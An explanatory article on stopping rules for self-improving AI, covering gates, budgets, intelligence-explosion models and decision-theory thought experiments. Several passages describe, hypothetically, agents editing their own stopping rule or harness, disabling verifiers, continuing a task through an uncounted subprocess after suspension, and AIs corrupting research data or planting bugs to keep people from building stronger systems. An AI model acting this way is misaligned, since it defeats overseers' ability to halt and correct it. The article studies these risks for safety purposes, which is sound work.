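# Stopping Rules for Self-Improving AI Systems

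## What a stopping rule for a self-improving system is

A self-improving AI system changes itself or its output to do better at a task. It may revise a draft answer, edit the instructions it works from, rewrite its software or retrain the numerical weights that hold what a neural network has learned. A stopping rule is the condition that ends this process. Stopping rules are older than language models. Evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions over many generations, commonly stop when a candidate is good enough, the computing budget runs out or scores level off. Their search procedure usually stays fixed while the candidates change, whereas a self-improving system may also be able to change the procedure and sometimes the stopping rule.

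Suppose a company has a coding agent, which consists of a language model that can read files, run commands and edit programs, and the ordinary software that connects it to a computer. The company tells the agent to rewrite its own tools until it can repair 95% of reported bugs in the company's products. At the start, it repairs 70 of 100 test bugs. It reads the records of its failures, finds that its search tool cuts off long files, and writes a better one. It then repairs 74 bugs on the same test, so it keeps the new tool. A later change to its planning code lowers the score to 71, so it restores the old code.

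Researchers have built systems much like this. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports that edits to an agent's harness, the software around the model, raised its score from 46.1% to 57.0% when it ran on the language model GLM-5. Some edits preserved changes to the working environment from one command to the next, and others got the agent to move sooner from exploring a problem to writing and testing a solution.

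This cycle is a self-improvement loop. The proposer is whatever suggests the next change, in this case the language model. The incumbent is the current version, and the gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) writes the gate as a function V(p, q), where p is the incumbent and q is the proposed replacement. The loop adopts q only if V(p, q) = 1. If the gate rejects q, the next round starts from p again, as described in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 methods.

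The company wants true quality, which is the share of all such bugs that the agent would repair properly, including bugs that nobody has reported yet. It has only a proxy score, 74 out of 100. Some stand-in of this kind is unavoidable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes one in its definition of self-improvement, which says that a system improves itself when it helps to produce a better version of itself or its output and some evaluator defines "better".

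### Halting, switching off and terminating

A self-improving system halts when it stops changing itself, though it can keep working. An agent that repairs bugs, for example, may stop at the fourteenth version of its tools and go on using them for years, whereas switching it off would end the repairs as well.

Termination, in the computing sense of a program running to its end, is different again. The agent's program may terminate after every test bug while the improvement loop continues, because the loop starts the program again. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for coding tools. An agent's inner cycle of calling tools ends with a final response, an achieved goal or a time limit, and an outer loop decides whether to start another run. The paper describes a technique from July 2025 in which an endless command-line loop restarts a coding agent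 with a blank context each time a run ends and keeps its progress in files. Conversely, a web server may run without ever terminating and never change its own code.

### Five kinds of stopping rule

The rules differ mainly in how much somebody has to know about the system in order to apply them.

| Stopping rule | In the coding-agent example | What applying it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Target reached | The agent repairs 95 of the 100 test bugs | A measure of quality and a threshold on it |
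| No further progress | Ten changes in a row fail to raise the score | A history of scores, and some idea of how much they vary by chance |
| Budget spent | The loop has run 200 rounds or cost $5,000 | A meter; no knowledge of quality |
| Constraint violated | A change deletes customer data in a test, or touches files outside the tools folder | A list of forbidden events and a way to detect them |
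| Outside order | An engineer tells the loop to end | A person with grounds for the order, and a channel that still works |

A target rule on its own may never stop the system. Suppose the target is 95% and the agent starts at 70%, then gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, with each gain half the last. Its score approaches 90% and never reaches 95%, although every round is an improvement. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) assumes that every round of revision raises a score that cannot exceed 1, and concedes that this fixed maximum is the assumption most open to doubt. A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, but a goal like "make the software faster" has no obvious maximum, so a no-progress rule might take a long time to stop the system.

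Target rules can also take effect late. The loop measures the agent's score only between changes, so one change might raise it from 93 to 98, an overshoot of 3 points if the target is 95. Overshoot is a bonus in bug repair, but it is a problem when the target is meant to limit what a system can do.

For these reasons, engineers tend to combine rules. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a hard cap, a budget and no-progress detection in every loop. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, describes a loop similar to the 95% agent, except that it improves a project's tests rather than the agent itself. The loop ends in "success" at full test coverage, "no progress" after two rounds without improvement, or "exhausted" when it reaches its turn limit. Macedo insists on separate names for these endings so that nobody records a spent budget as a success. Of fifty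 published loops that he classified by hand, 74% named their end states and 66% set a goal that a program or a fixed rule could verify. All fifty came from a single public catalogue and he ran none of them, so the figures show how people write stopping rules but not how well the rules work.

Lulla and colleagues relay a practitioner's report that a loop for repairing failed software builds, run without a budget, consumed roughly eight million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) in 48 hours. They also found that practitioners agree on stop conditions, token budgets and a documented way to pause a running loop, but that much of this agreement traces back to the same few blog posts.

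### Specifying the target, detecting it, and halting

People who ask whether a self-improving system can stop at "good enough" tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone can specify the target, whether anyone can tell that the system has reached it, and whether the system will then halt.

A target of fixing "95% of bugs" is too vague to apply as written. An agent that repairs every spelling mistake and misses every security hole could meet it. The company must decide whether to weight bugs by severity, whether a repair that creates a new fault counts, and how long a repair may take. Some goals can't be specified this way at all. Macedo's example is a request for a Nobel-worthy novel, for which no reproducible check exists.

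With the target settled, detection is a matter of evidence. An agent that truly repairs 90% of bugs will still repair 95 or more of a random 100 about 6% of the time. If the loop ends on such a lucky run, that is a false stop: the proxy score met the target and true quality did not. Chance is only one source of error, since repeated selection for a high score can itself pull the score away from true quality. There is a difficulty of scope as well. A repaired bug shows that this repair worked, whereas the company wants to know whether the new search tool helps with the next thousand. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the gain from a change as an average over the tasks on which the agent will reuse it:

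ΔJ = E[s(new version, task) − s(old version, task)]

Here s is the score on a task, both versions get the same computing budget, and E is the average over tasks and the randomness of each run. They recommend estimating it on held-out tasks, which played no part in producing the change.

Enforcement is whatever makes the loop actually end, and it depends on where the rule is stored and who can change it. Chen and colleagues count stopping rules as part of the harness, along with prompts, tools and memory, and they note that the agent can edit the harness. In the example, the line of code that compares the score with 95 might be in the folder the agent can rewrite. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system in which an agent edits the harness but has read-only access to the verifier, the run records and the model's settings. This blocks shortcuts such as disabling the verifier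 or raising the model's reasoning budget. Other loops end when the model judges that it has finished. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) found that models differ so much in this respect that it recommends testing specifically for stopping behaviour.

Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A timer that withdraws the agent's permission to edit its tools after a week reliably enforces a stop without any target. Even a precise target and an excellent test won't stop the system if no part of the loop acts on the test's result.

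### Expected utility

Theoretical work on whether an agent would carry on usually describes the agent's choices in terms of expected utility. Utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the incumbent repairs exactly 90 of 100 bugs, and a proposed rewrite, which can't be tested first, has a 60% chance of repairing 96 and a 40% chance of repairing only 80. If utility is the number of bugs repaired, keeping the incumbent has an expected utility of 90 and adopting the rewrite has 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 80 = 89.6, so the agent keeps the incumbent. If utility is 1 for repairing at least 95 bugs and 0 otherwise, the expected utilities are 0 and 0.6, so the agent adopts the rewrite.

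A maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer accepts any action it judges good enough. With a standard of 85 expected repairs, the satisficer could choose either option.

Utility in this sense is the agent's own criterion, which may differ both from the proxy score and from what the designers want. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) models error on data separately from the utility by which the agent decides whether to modify itself. That utility may also include computing costs or other constraints, and the agent adopts a change only when it can prove that the change raises its utility. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses "utility" for a performance score, and defines the aim of designing such agents as maximising the sum of that score over a sequence of tasks. The formula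 doesn't specify a score that is high enough, so a designer who wants such a threshold has to add it.

### What the system changes

The 95% agent rewrites its tools. Other systems change other things, and a stopping rule that serves well for one may fail for another.

In the most limited case, a model improves only its answer. It criticises its draft and writes a new one while its weights stay fixed, and the improvement disappears when the episode ends. A false stop results in one mediocre answer. Surveys disagree on whether this is self-improvement. Chen and colleagues include it. Zhou and colleagues exclude it because a better patch, for example, changes the program being repaired but not the agent, and Gao and colleagues likewise require a lasting effect on the system's behaviour.

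An edit to a system's prompt, the standing instructions its model receives, affects every later task, although a person can read the edited prompt and restore the old one in seconds. A stopping rule that checks only the task that led to the edit will miss any damage the edit does on other tasks.

The surrounding code includes the tools, the memory, the test runner and often the stopping rule itself, so enforcing the rule depends on file permissions. Constraint rules suit this code well because software can inspect each edit before it takes effect. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends trying proposed changes in an isolated environment, testing them against fixed regression suites (tests that catch the loss of something that used to work) and referring risky ones to people.

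A weight update may change millions of numbers, none of which a reviewer can interpret by inspection, so a constraint rule has to rely on testing behaviour. Zhou and colleagues argue that deeper changes influence more decisions and are harder to attribute or reverse. But Chen and colleagues observe that engineers can roll back a bad weight update, while a corrupted skill in a library that many agents share will spread. Both seem right, because it is simple to restore a saved copy of the weights but not to remove one bad lesson and keep the good ones. Most current work stays at the shallower levels. Of the 108 methods in the survey by Zhou and colleagues, 14 mainly update weights.

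The most far-reaching changes are those to the training process, meaning the data, reward signal or algorithm that will produce the next model. A stopping rule attached to the current model may not carry over to the next one. A budget of 200 rounds also allows more improvement if each round makes the next more productive, which is the possibility behind arguments about runaway improvement. Wang and colleagues list an agent's update rules, including when they stop, among the things it might modify, and they list the filter that approves its edits separately. If the system can make such changes, a 95% target holds only as long as it changes neither the target nor the test.

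The central distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they collected study the bounded kind, usually with an automatic signal used to evaluate each change and a person auditing the results.

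## The intelligence-explosion argument and whether improvement stops by itself

The fear that open-ended self-improvement could run away is much older than today's AI systems. The classic argument dates from 1965, and it leaves open how fast the improvement would go and whether it would level off. Anyone who wants to halt a system at a chosen point needs to know both.

### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it. Irving John Good was a British statistician, and his reasoning runs as follows:

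1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

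The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs more than Good supplied. The premises don't establish how much better each new machine would be, so the gains might shrink from one generation to the next. They also establish only that a machine could design its successor, not that it would. A stopping rule is an attempt to prevent a machine with that ability from using it.

Writers who repeat the argument often drop the proviso about docility. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015), for example, quotes the passage only as far as the last invention. Yet the proviso is the only part of the argument that deals with control, and it relies on the machine to tell people how to control it. Good did not propose a level at which improvement should stop, and he thought human survival depended on building the machine early.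 He also expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess, so the docility of the first machine is little evidence that later ones would be docile.

### Seed AI and the returns on improvement

Good's argument began with a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed starting with a seed AI, a far less capable program that is built to improve itself and needs to be good only at designing AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues describe how machines that have made themselves smarter find opportunities for improvement that they had previously missed. Nobody knows how capable the seed would have to be. Yampolskiy guesses roughly human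 level but does not rule out a lower one.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 as a mathematical induction. If every AI can produce a slightly more capable one, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. Yampolskiy notes that this relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If each generation is 10% more capable than the last, the twenty-fifth is almost eleven times as capable as the original. But if the first gain is 10% of the original's capability and each later gain is half the one before, no generation ever exceeds the original by more than 20%.

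Chalmers also raised the possibility that the quality people want to increase has little to do with skill at designing AI. The coding agent that aims to repair 95% of bugs might become excellent at repairs without getting better at rewriting its own tools. Unlike Good, he made the explosion conditional on the absence of "defeaters", which include disasters, a disinclination to build the next generation, and active prevention. A working stopping rule would be a defeater in this sense.

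In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much an AI gains when it uses its abilities to improve itself. He distinguished three increasingly steep trajectories, which he called "fizzle", "combust" and "explode".

### How late a check can come

A simple equation makes the difference between such trajectories precise:

dI/dt = cI^k

Suppose a system's capability I grows according to dI/dt = cI^k, where c sets the overall pace and k measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further growth. If k is below 1, the system keeps improving but its percentage growth rate falls. If k equals 1, that rate is constant and growth is exponential. If k is above 1, the rate rises and I reaches infinity at a finite time. No physical system can reach infinite capability, so the equation must break down before then, though perhaps long after the system has passed any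 target its designers had in mind.

Suppose the system starts at I = 1, with c = 1 and a target of I = 10. The table shows when the system reaches the target, the value of I if a check comes 0.09 time units late, and how long the system takes to overshoot the target by 10%.

| k | I(t) | Reaches 10 at | Value 0.09 later | Time from 10 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | t = 4.32 | 10.3 | 0.31 |
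| 1 | e^t | t = 2.30 | 10.9 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | t = 0.90 | 100 | 0.009 |

With k = 2, a system meant to stop at 10 reaches 100 if it is stopped late by a tenth of the time it has been running. The same delay hardly matters with k = 0.5. Keeping the overshoot within 10% would require checking the first system about 34 times as often as the second. After reaching a target T, a system takes roughly f × T^(1−k)/c to exceed it by a small fraction f, so a higher target requires more frequent checks when k is above 1 and allows less frequent ones when k is below 1.

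These figures assume that the system keeps changing between checks. If a gate must measure every change before the system adopts it, faster growth brings the checks closer together, and the overshoot can't exceed the effect of one change. This works only if the test keeps pace with the proposer and the system can't bypass the gate.

### How strong is the feedback now?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) in effect estimates k for AI research as a whole, including human researchers and their computers. It measures progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level, which has a definite unit, unlike "intelligence". By one such measure, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

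The quantity that corresponds to k is an elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. It is the sum of two effects. The first is that existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. If the total is above 1, progress accelerates without additional people or chips, which is called self-sustaining acceleration. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first effect alone is well below 1, and those industries have needed ever more researchers to keep growing steadily.

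Whether the second effect makes up the difference depends on the product of three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues put the return on research effort at about 1, because they estimate that effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. They put the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency at about 6.5, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. There is almost no direct evidence for the third number, the response of research effort to AI capability. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

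Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, based on a survey in which engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its Claude models, over a period when those models rose 16 points on the index. The authors think fourfold is very likely too high, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

The feedback therefore appears too weak at present, but this depends heavily on the inputs. The paper also lists an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Replacing the threefold figure with this one, and changing nothing else, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9%. Another listed estimate, 2.5-fold growth, raises it to about 18%. In a 2026 research note for METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they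 could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The strength of the feedback probably isn't constant either. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research productivity than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold by another route. His reproduction number, which resembles the one epidemiologists use for infections, is

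R = χa/σ

Here, a is the gain in research productivity that a more capable AI could bring, χ is the fraction of this gain that survives testing and integration into the next system, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if R is below 1, its effects die away. In his basic model, more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing R. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a runaway has begun, and a runaway may look like ordinary progress at first.

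Burtsev's model also includes the delay before an improvement in AI benefits the research that produces the next one. However fast the research goes, a small extra gain can multiply by at most R in each such delay. This gives overseers limited reassurance, because the underlying progress may still be very fast. In his illustrative scenarios, artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence across a set of important tasks) lies at 0.5 on a scale whose upper limit is 1, and superintelligence lies at 0.8. Moving from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback, but 0.45 years with the strongest feedback he considers. That is shorter than the half-year delay he assumes for a single cycle, so an inspection once per cycle could miss the whole transition. The scenarios are not forecasts, because he chose the strength of the feedback to produce contrasting cases and no measurements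 yet constrain it.

### The case for a natural plateau

If improvement levelled off by itself, a stopping rule might be unnecessary. Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that improvement will level off. In the table's slowest case, the system passes 10, 100 and every other level if it runs long enough. Improvement levels off only if there is a ceiling, or at least an obstacle that further improvement can't remove.

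Yampolskiy collects reasons to expect self-improvement to reach a limit. Physics limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store. Some problems have a best possible solution. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, for example, more intelligence can't improve its play. He also describes applying a program that makes other programs run faster to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop getting faster. But the method of improvement never changes in this example, and Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that can replace their method.

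Some of his arguments, if they worked, would rule out much more than an explosion. One is a proof by contradiction. If a program that can't solve a problem could rewrite itself into one that can, then the rewriting was part of its solution and it could solve the problem all along. The same reasoning would show that students can't learn anything, because a student who learns calculus could already do calculus. He also cites a more careful result from Matt Mahoney, that the information content of the nth version of a self-improving program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the first version and the number n are enough to reconstruct it. This limits a closed system's knowledge more than its skill, since a short program can play chess very well given enough computing time. The result doesn't cover a system that takes in new data.

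In his "convergence theory", Yampolskiy proposes that if intelligence has an upper limit, self-improving systems with different starting points will all reach it, then shrink their code until they share the same compact design. He concedes that they may not converge if intelligence has no limit, or if many equally short programs can reach the maximum. He therefore assumes a limit and describes what would happen once systems reached it.

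The evidence for nearer obstacles comes from AI research itself. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. Many observers say the agent's contributions so far are the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty add that the part of a process AI can't improve may limit the whole. Suppose training a model involves two steps that cost the same, and AI makes only the second one cheaper. Even if that step became free, training would still cost half as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. They expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls.

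Experiments may be a bottleneck for self-improvement. By one estimate, 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. Even a brilliant automated researcher would have to wait for its experiments to finish. The extent to which better ideas can replace experiments is unknown. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure it, which was inconclusive.

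Most of these arguments have good replies. Yampolskiy himself thinks the ultimate limits are probably so far off that a system approaching them would look superintelligent to us. Obstacles can also be overcome. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips for experiments, and AI may learn to help with the parts of research it can't yet do. In Burtsev's model, a scientific breakthrough raises the ceiling and can start another round of rapid growth. The METR note reviews the possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, and finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. Improvement seems very likely to level off eventually, but there is little basis for saying at what point.

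### Why a plateau is not a target

Even if improvement were certain to plateau, the plateau would be a poor substitute for a stopping rule, because nobody has chosen where it lies. The coding agent whose gains halve each round levels off at 90% and never reaches its target of 95%. If the target is a safety limit, the danger is that the plateau lies above it. In Burtsev's strongest scenario, the feedback weakens as the system nears the ceiling of 1, but by then the system has long passed both 0.5 and 0.8, so the ceiling would not help a designer who wanted it to halt at AGI.

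A plateau may also be temporary. A system that stops improving because it lacks computing power can resume when somebody installs more chips. Burtsev assumes for illustration that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of AGI and that the effective supply grows by about 25% a year. If the supply were just enough for AGI, the hundredfold increase would take around 18 years. The length of that delay depends on construction and investment, not on anyone's judgment of how capable the system should be.

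People could set such a limit deliberately if they controlled the scarce resource and knew how much capability a given amount of it would produce. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. If T stays fixed, capability can't rise above T² however good the algorithms become, so a limit on T would be a budget rule with a known result. The actual relation between computing power and capability is much less certain, and it changes whenever somebody finds an algorithm that needs less computing power.

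Halting one system may not be enough to stop improvement. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can have a combined reproduction number above 1 even when each laboratory's own number is below 1, provided they learn enough from one another. Improvement could then continue elsewhere after one system had reached its target and stopped, and that system's owners would be under pressure to restart it.

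### Early proposals for a deliberate limit

Yampolskiy would like to program a seed AI to improve itself until it reaches a certain level of intelligence, then pause and wait for instructions. He lists this among the properties that researchers need to investigate, but he offers no design. He also notes that detecting that level would be hard, because the system would have to test intelligence above its own and nobody knows how to do that.

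In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky had proposed a related rule called "controlled ascent". The system tracks how fast it is improving and pauses if that rate jumps suddenly, so that the programmers can step in. The pause is meant to gain time before a runaway. In the growth equation, an alarm set on the percentage growth rate would eventually go off if k were 2. If k were 0.5, that rate would only fall, so the system could pass any level without setting off the alarm.

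Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggested in 2012 that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would hold back the development of anything more advanced until people understood the risks better. It would enforce this through worldwide surveillance and a force of robots, so the proposal at least addresses the problem that halting one system leaves others free to continue. The Nanny's built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and a duty to hand over control within 200 years. Goertzel's limit is thus one of the system's own goals, and it holds only as long as no other goal gives the system a stronger reason to upgrade.

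## An agent given a finite target

Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny's limit to be one of its own goals. The simplest goal with a limit is one that an agent can finish, such as making a set number of objects or reaching a set score, and it seems obvious that an agent will stop once it has finished. Whether it does depends on how it chooses its actions. (Writers on this subject say that an agent "wants" or "fears" something as shorthand for which actions its decision rule favours.)

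### The paperclip count and the cauldron

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an agent whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. Suppose the agent maximises expected utility, and its utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. It can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, because the cameras, counters and memory it uses to count the paperclips might be faulty. Making another batch would guard against a miscount, so it has a higher expected utility than stopping, unless the utility function also penalises making more. Asking for exactly a million paperclips doesn't help, because the agent then puts its effort into recounting them and building better instruments to count with.

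Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the same point with a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In a 2017 talk at Google, MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, he gave the broom a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. A broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, will look for ways to use them to raise that probability. It fetches more water in case the cauldron has a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim. Yudkowsky had used the same function in an earlier talk, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, as an example of a goal that seems harmless because it concerns only one cauldron.

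One problem is that the function omits most of what Mickey cares about. Soares suggests −10 for a flooded workshop and −1,000,000 for a death, and the function would need many more such terms. The other problem is that, even if flooding did no harm, maximising expected utility would turn a bounded goal into an open-ended one, because the broom can't score more than 1 but can always try to make a score of 1 more likely.

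Soares notes that a real agent considers only as many actions as it has time for. A broom with a weak search might therefore stop because it can't find anything else worth doing. Self-improvement would remove this accidental protection, since a better search finds more ways to gain the last fraction of a percent. He also warns that a system with a limited overall goal may contain parts that optimise something without limit, such as memory use. A coding agent could have met its 95% target while one of its components kept rewriting the search tool to make it faster.

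### When another round is worth its cost

Suppose the company's coding agent has a utility of 1 if it truly repairs at least 95% of bugs and 0 otherwise. After many rounds of improvement it is 97% sure that it has reached the target, and one more round would make it 98% sure. If the round carries no penalty, continuing has an expected utility of 0.98 and stopping has one of 0.97, so the agent continues.

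More testing alone would not produce this gain. The agent's present confidence must equal the average confidence it expects to have after the tests, so the chance of a reassuring result comes with a chance of a worrying one. The extra round has value because the agent can correct whatever the tests uncover.

If each round removes a third of the remaining doubt, the agent's doubt falls from 3% to 2%, then 1.33%, then 0.89%. It never reaches zero, so an agent that loses nothing by running another round never stops.

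Now suppose each round costs $25 and success is worth $10,000 to the company. If the utility function includes this cost, each round subtracts 0.0025 from the agent's utility, equivalent to losing a quarter of a percentage point of confidence.

| Extra round | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain, in points | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.00% | 98.00% | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 98.00% | 98.67% | 0.67 | +0.42 |
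| 3 | 98.67% | 99.11% | 0.44 | +0.19 |
| 4 | 99.11% | 99.41% | 0.30 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 99.41% | 99.60% | 0.20 | −0.05 |

The agent runs four more rounds and stops. A cost can therefore halt a maximiser, but the stopping point depends on the size of the cost. At $2.50 a round, the agent would run ten more rounds, and a self-improving agent may well find ways to make its own rounds cheaper.

The penalty must also cover everything that matters. If it covers only computing time, the agent will ignore a small risk that its next rewrite will disrupt the company's network. And the penalty must apply however the agent does the work. Soares points out that an agent ordered to suspend itself might do so while a subprocess continues the task. A penalty per round has the same weakness if the agent can start a second program whose rounds nobody counts.

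### Why almost any goal favours self-improvement

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) gives a general reason to expect agents to improve themselves. An agent with a goal compares possible actions, including changes to its own software or hardware, by how well they serve that goal. Many such changes would do damage, but some would make the agent better at everything it does afterwards, and these lasting benefits can far exceed the resources needed to make the change. This reasoning applies to almost any goal, so self-improvement is an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues as a means to something else.

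The idea remains central to arguments about AI risk. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with whatever one wants. It adds that people might not like the changes an AI would choose.

The strength of the incentive to upgrade depends on how much the agent can still gain. For the coding agent that is 97% sure of success, even a perfect upgrade can add at most 0.03 to its expected utility. An agent whose utility rises with every bug it ever repairs has no such limit. A finite target therefore restrains a maximiser, because a small drawback or risk is enough to outweigh the remaining benefit. The restraint is weakest at the start, when the target is far off and an upgrade might determine whether the agent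 succeeds.

### Why an agent might refuse to improve itself

The improved agent may have different goals, a risk that could outweigh the benefit. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to. He starts from the standard case that advanced AI threatens people, which holds that any level of capability is compatible with any goal, that almost every goal makes power and self-preservation useful, and that it is hard to give a system exactly the goal one intends. These premises would apply equally if the builder were an AI.

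Suppose an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it. The steel collector may dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the collector the same goal as its maker might not help. If that goal counts only the paperclips an agent makes itself, the collector competes with its maker for the same metal.

The paperclip maker could instead train its successor, or retrain itself, on the same reward signal. Salib thinks this would also fail because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied its reward during training. In one experiment, an AI was rewarded for opening chests, each of which required a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. When researchers put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half the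 keys were useless. Similarly, the paperclip maker might have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learned to value casting it. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original agent would consider it a failure.

Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, understanding this risk, and giving a successor its own goals. It pauses if it understands the risk before it can pass on its goals. Otherwise it has no reason to pause and improves itself as soon as it can. Salib expects the understanding to come first, since an agent that deliberately improves itself must already grasp what its goals are and how a stronger agent might pursue them differently. He expects the ability to pass on goals to come last, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than to build one that also has the right goals.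 He observes that most people can follow the argument about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has worked out how to give an AI the intended goals.

He therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time once AIs reach roughly human-level abilities, "at least if AIs have their way". That qualification makes the prediction hard to test as long as people, rather than AIs, decide whether to train the next model.

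His argument is strongest when the coding agent is already likely to reach its target. Suppose an upgrade would raise its chance of success from 97% to 99% if its goal survives, and that the target is certainly lost if the goal changes. If d is the probability that the goal changes, upgrading has an expected utility of 0.99 × (1 − d), which exceeds 0.97 only if d is below about 2%. But if the agent's chance is only 50% without the upgrade and still 99% with it, upgrading is better for any d below about 49%. The risk of a changed goal can therefore do little to deter an agent that is far from its target.

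The argument also applies better to some changes than to others. Retraining a model's weights could well alter its goals, but fixing a search tool so that it no longer cuts off long files probably won't. Salib concedes that faster hardware is a relatively low-risk improvement, though he suspects that even a much faster copy of the same mind would develop new priorities. He also excludes tool-like systems from the argument if they have no model of their own goals, because they can't weigh the risk. Many current improvement loops may be of this kind, with a language model proposing changes because its instructions tell it to, even if it can explain the danger when asked.

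Even where the argument holds, the AI pauses only until it has worked out how to pass on its goals. Its designers choose neither how long the pause lasts nor how capable the AI is when it ends. Salib suggests that AIs might even cooperate to keep people from building stronger systems, by corrupting research data or planting bugs. An agent that declined to improve itself out of concern for its goals would be no more obedient than one that insisted on improving itself. The theory of self-modification by proof addresses whether an agent could ever be confident enough in its successor's goals.

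### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

A maximiser with a finite target keeps trying to raise the probability that it has met the target, however close to 1 that probability already is, unless the drawbacks outweigh the gain. A satisficer could accept 97%. In his 2011 post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a reason to doubt that satisficing solves the problem. His satisficer is satisfied when its expected utility reaches a threshold. If each paperclip is worth one unit of utility and the threshold is 9, a 90% chance of having made ten is enough.

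Armstrong's argument runs as follows:

1. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. So, if U is the utility function, E[U | an agent maximising U exists] ≥ E[U | an agent satisficing U exists]. (He excepts cases in which others penalise maximisers.)
3. If a satisficer has a strategy that reaches its threshold, it can also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to that.
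4. For a self-improving agent, this rewrite may be easier than carrying out a complicated strategy.

He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless they are very carefully programmed not to become maximisers.

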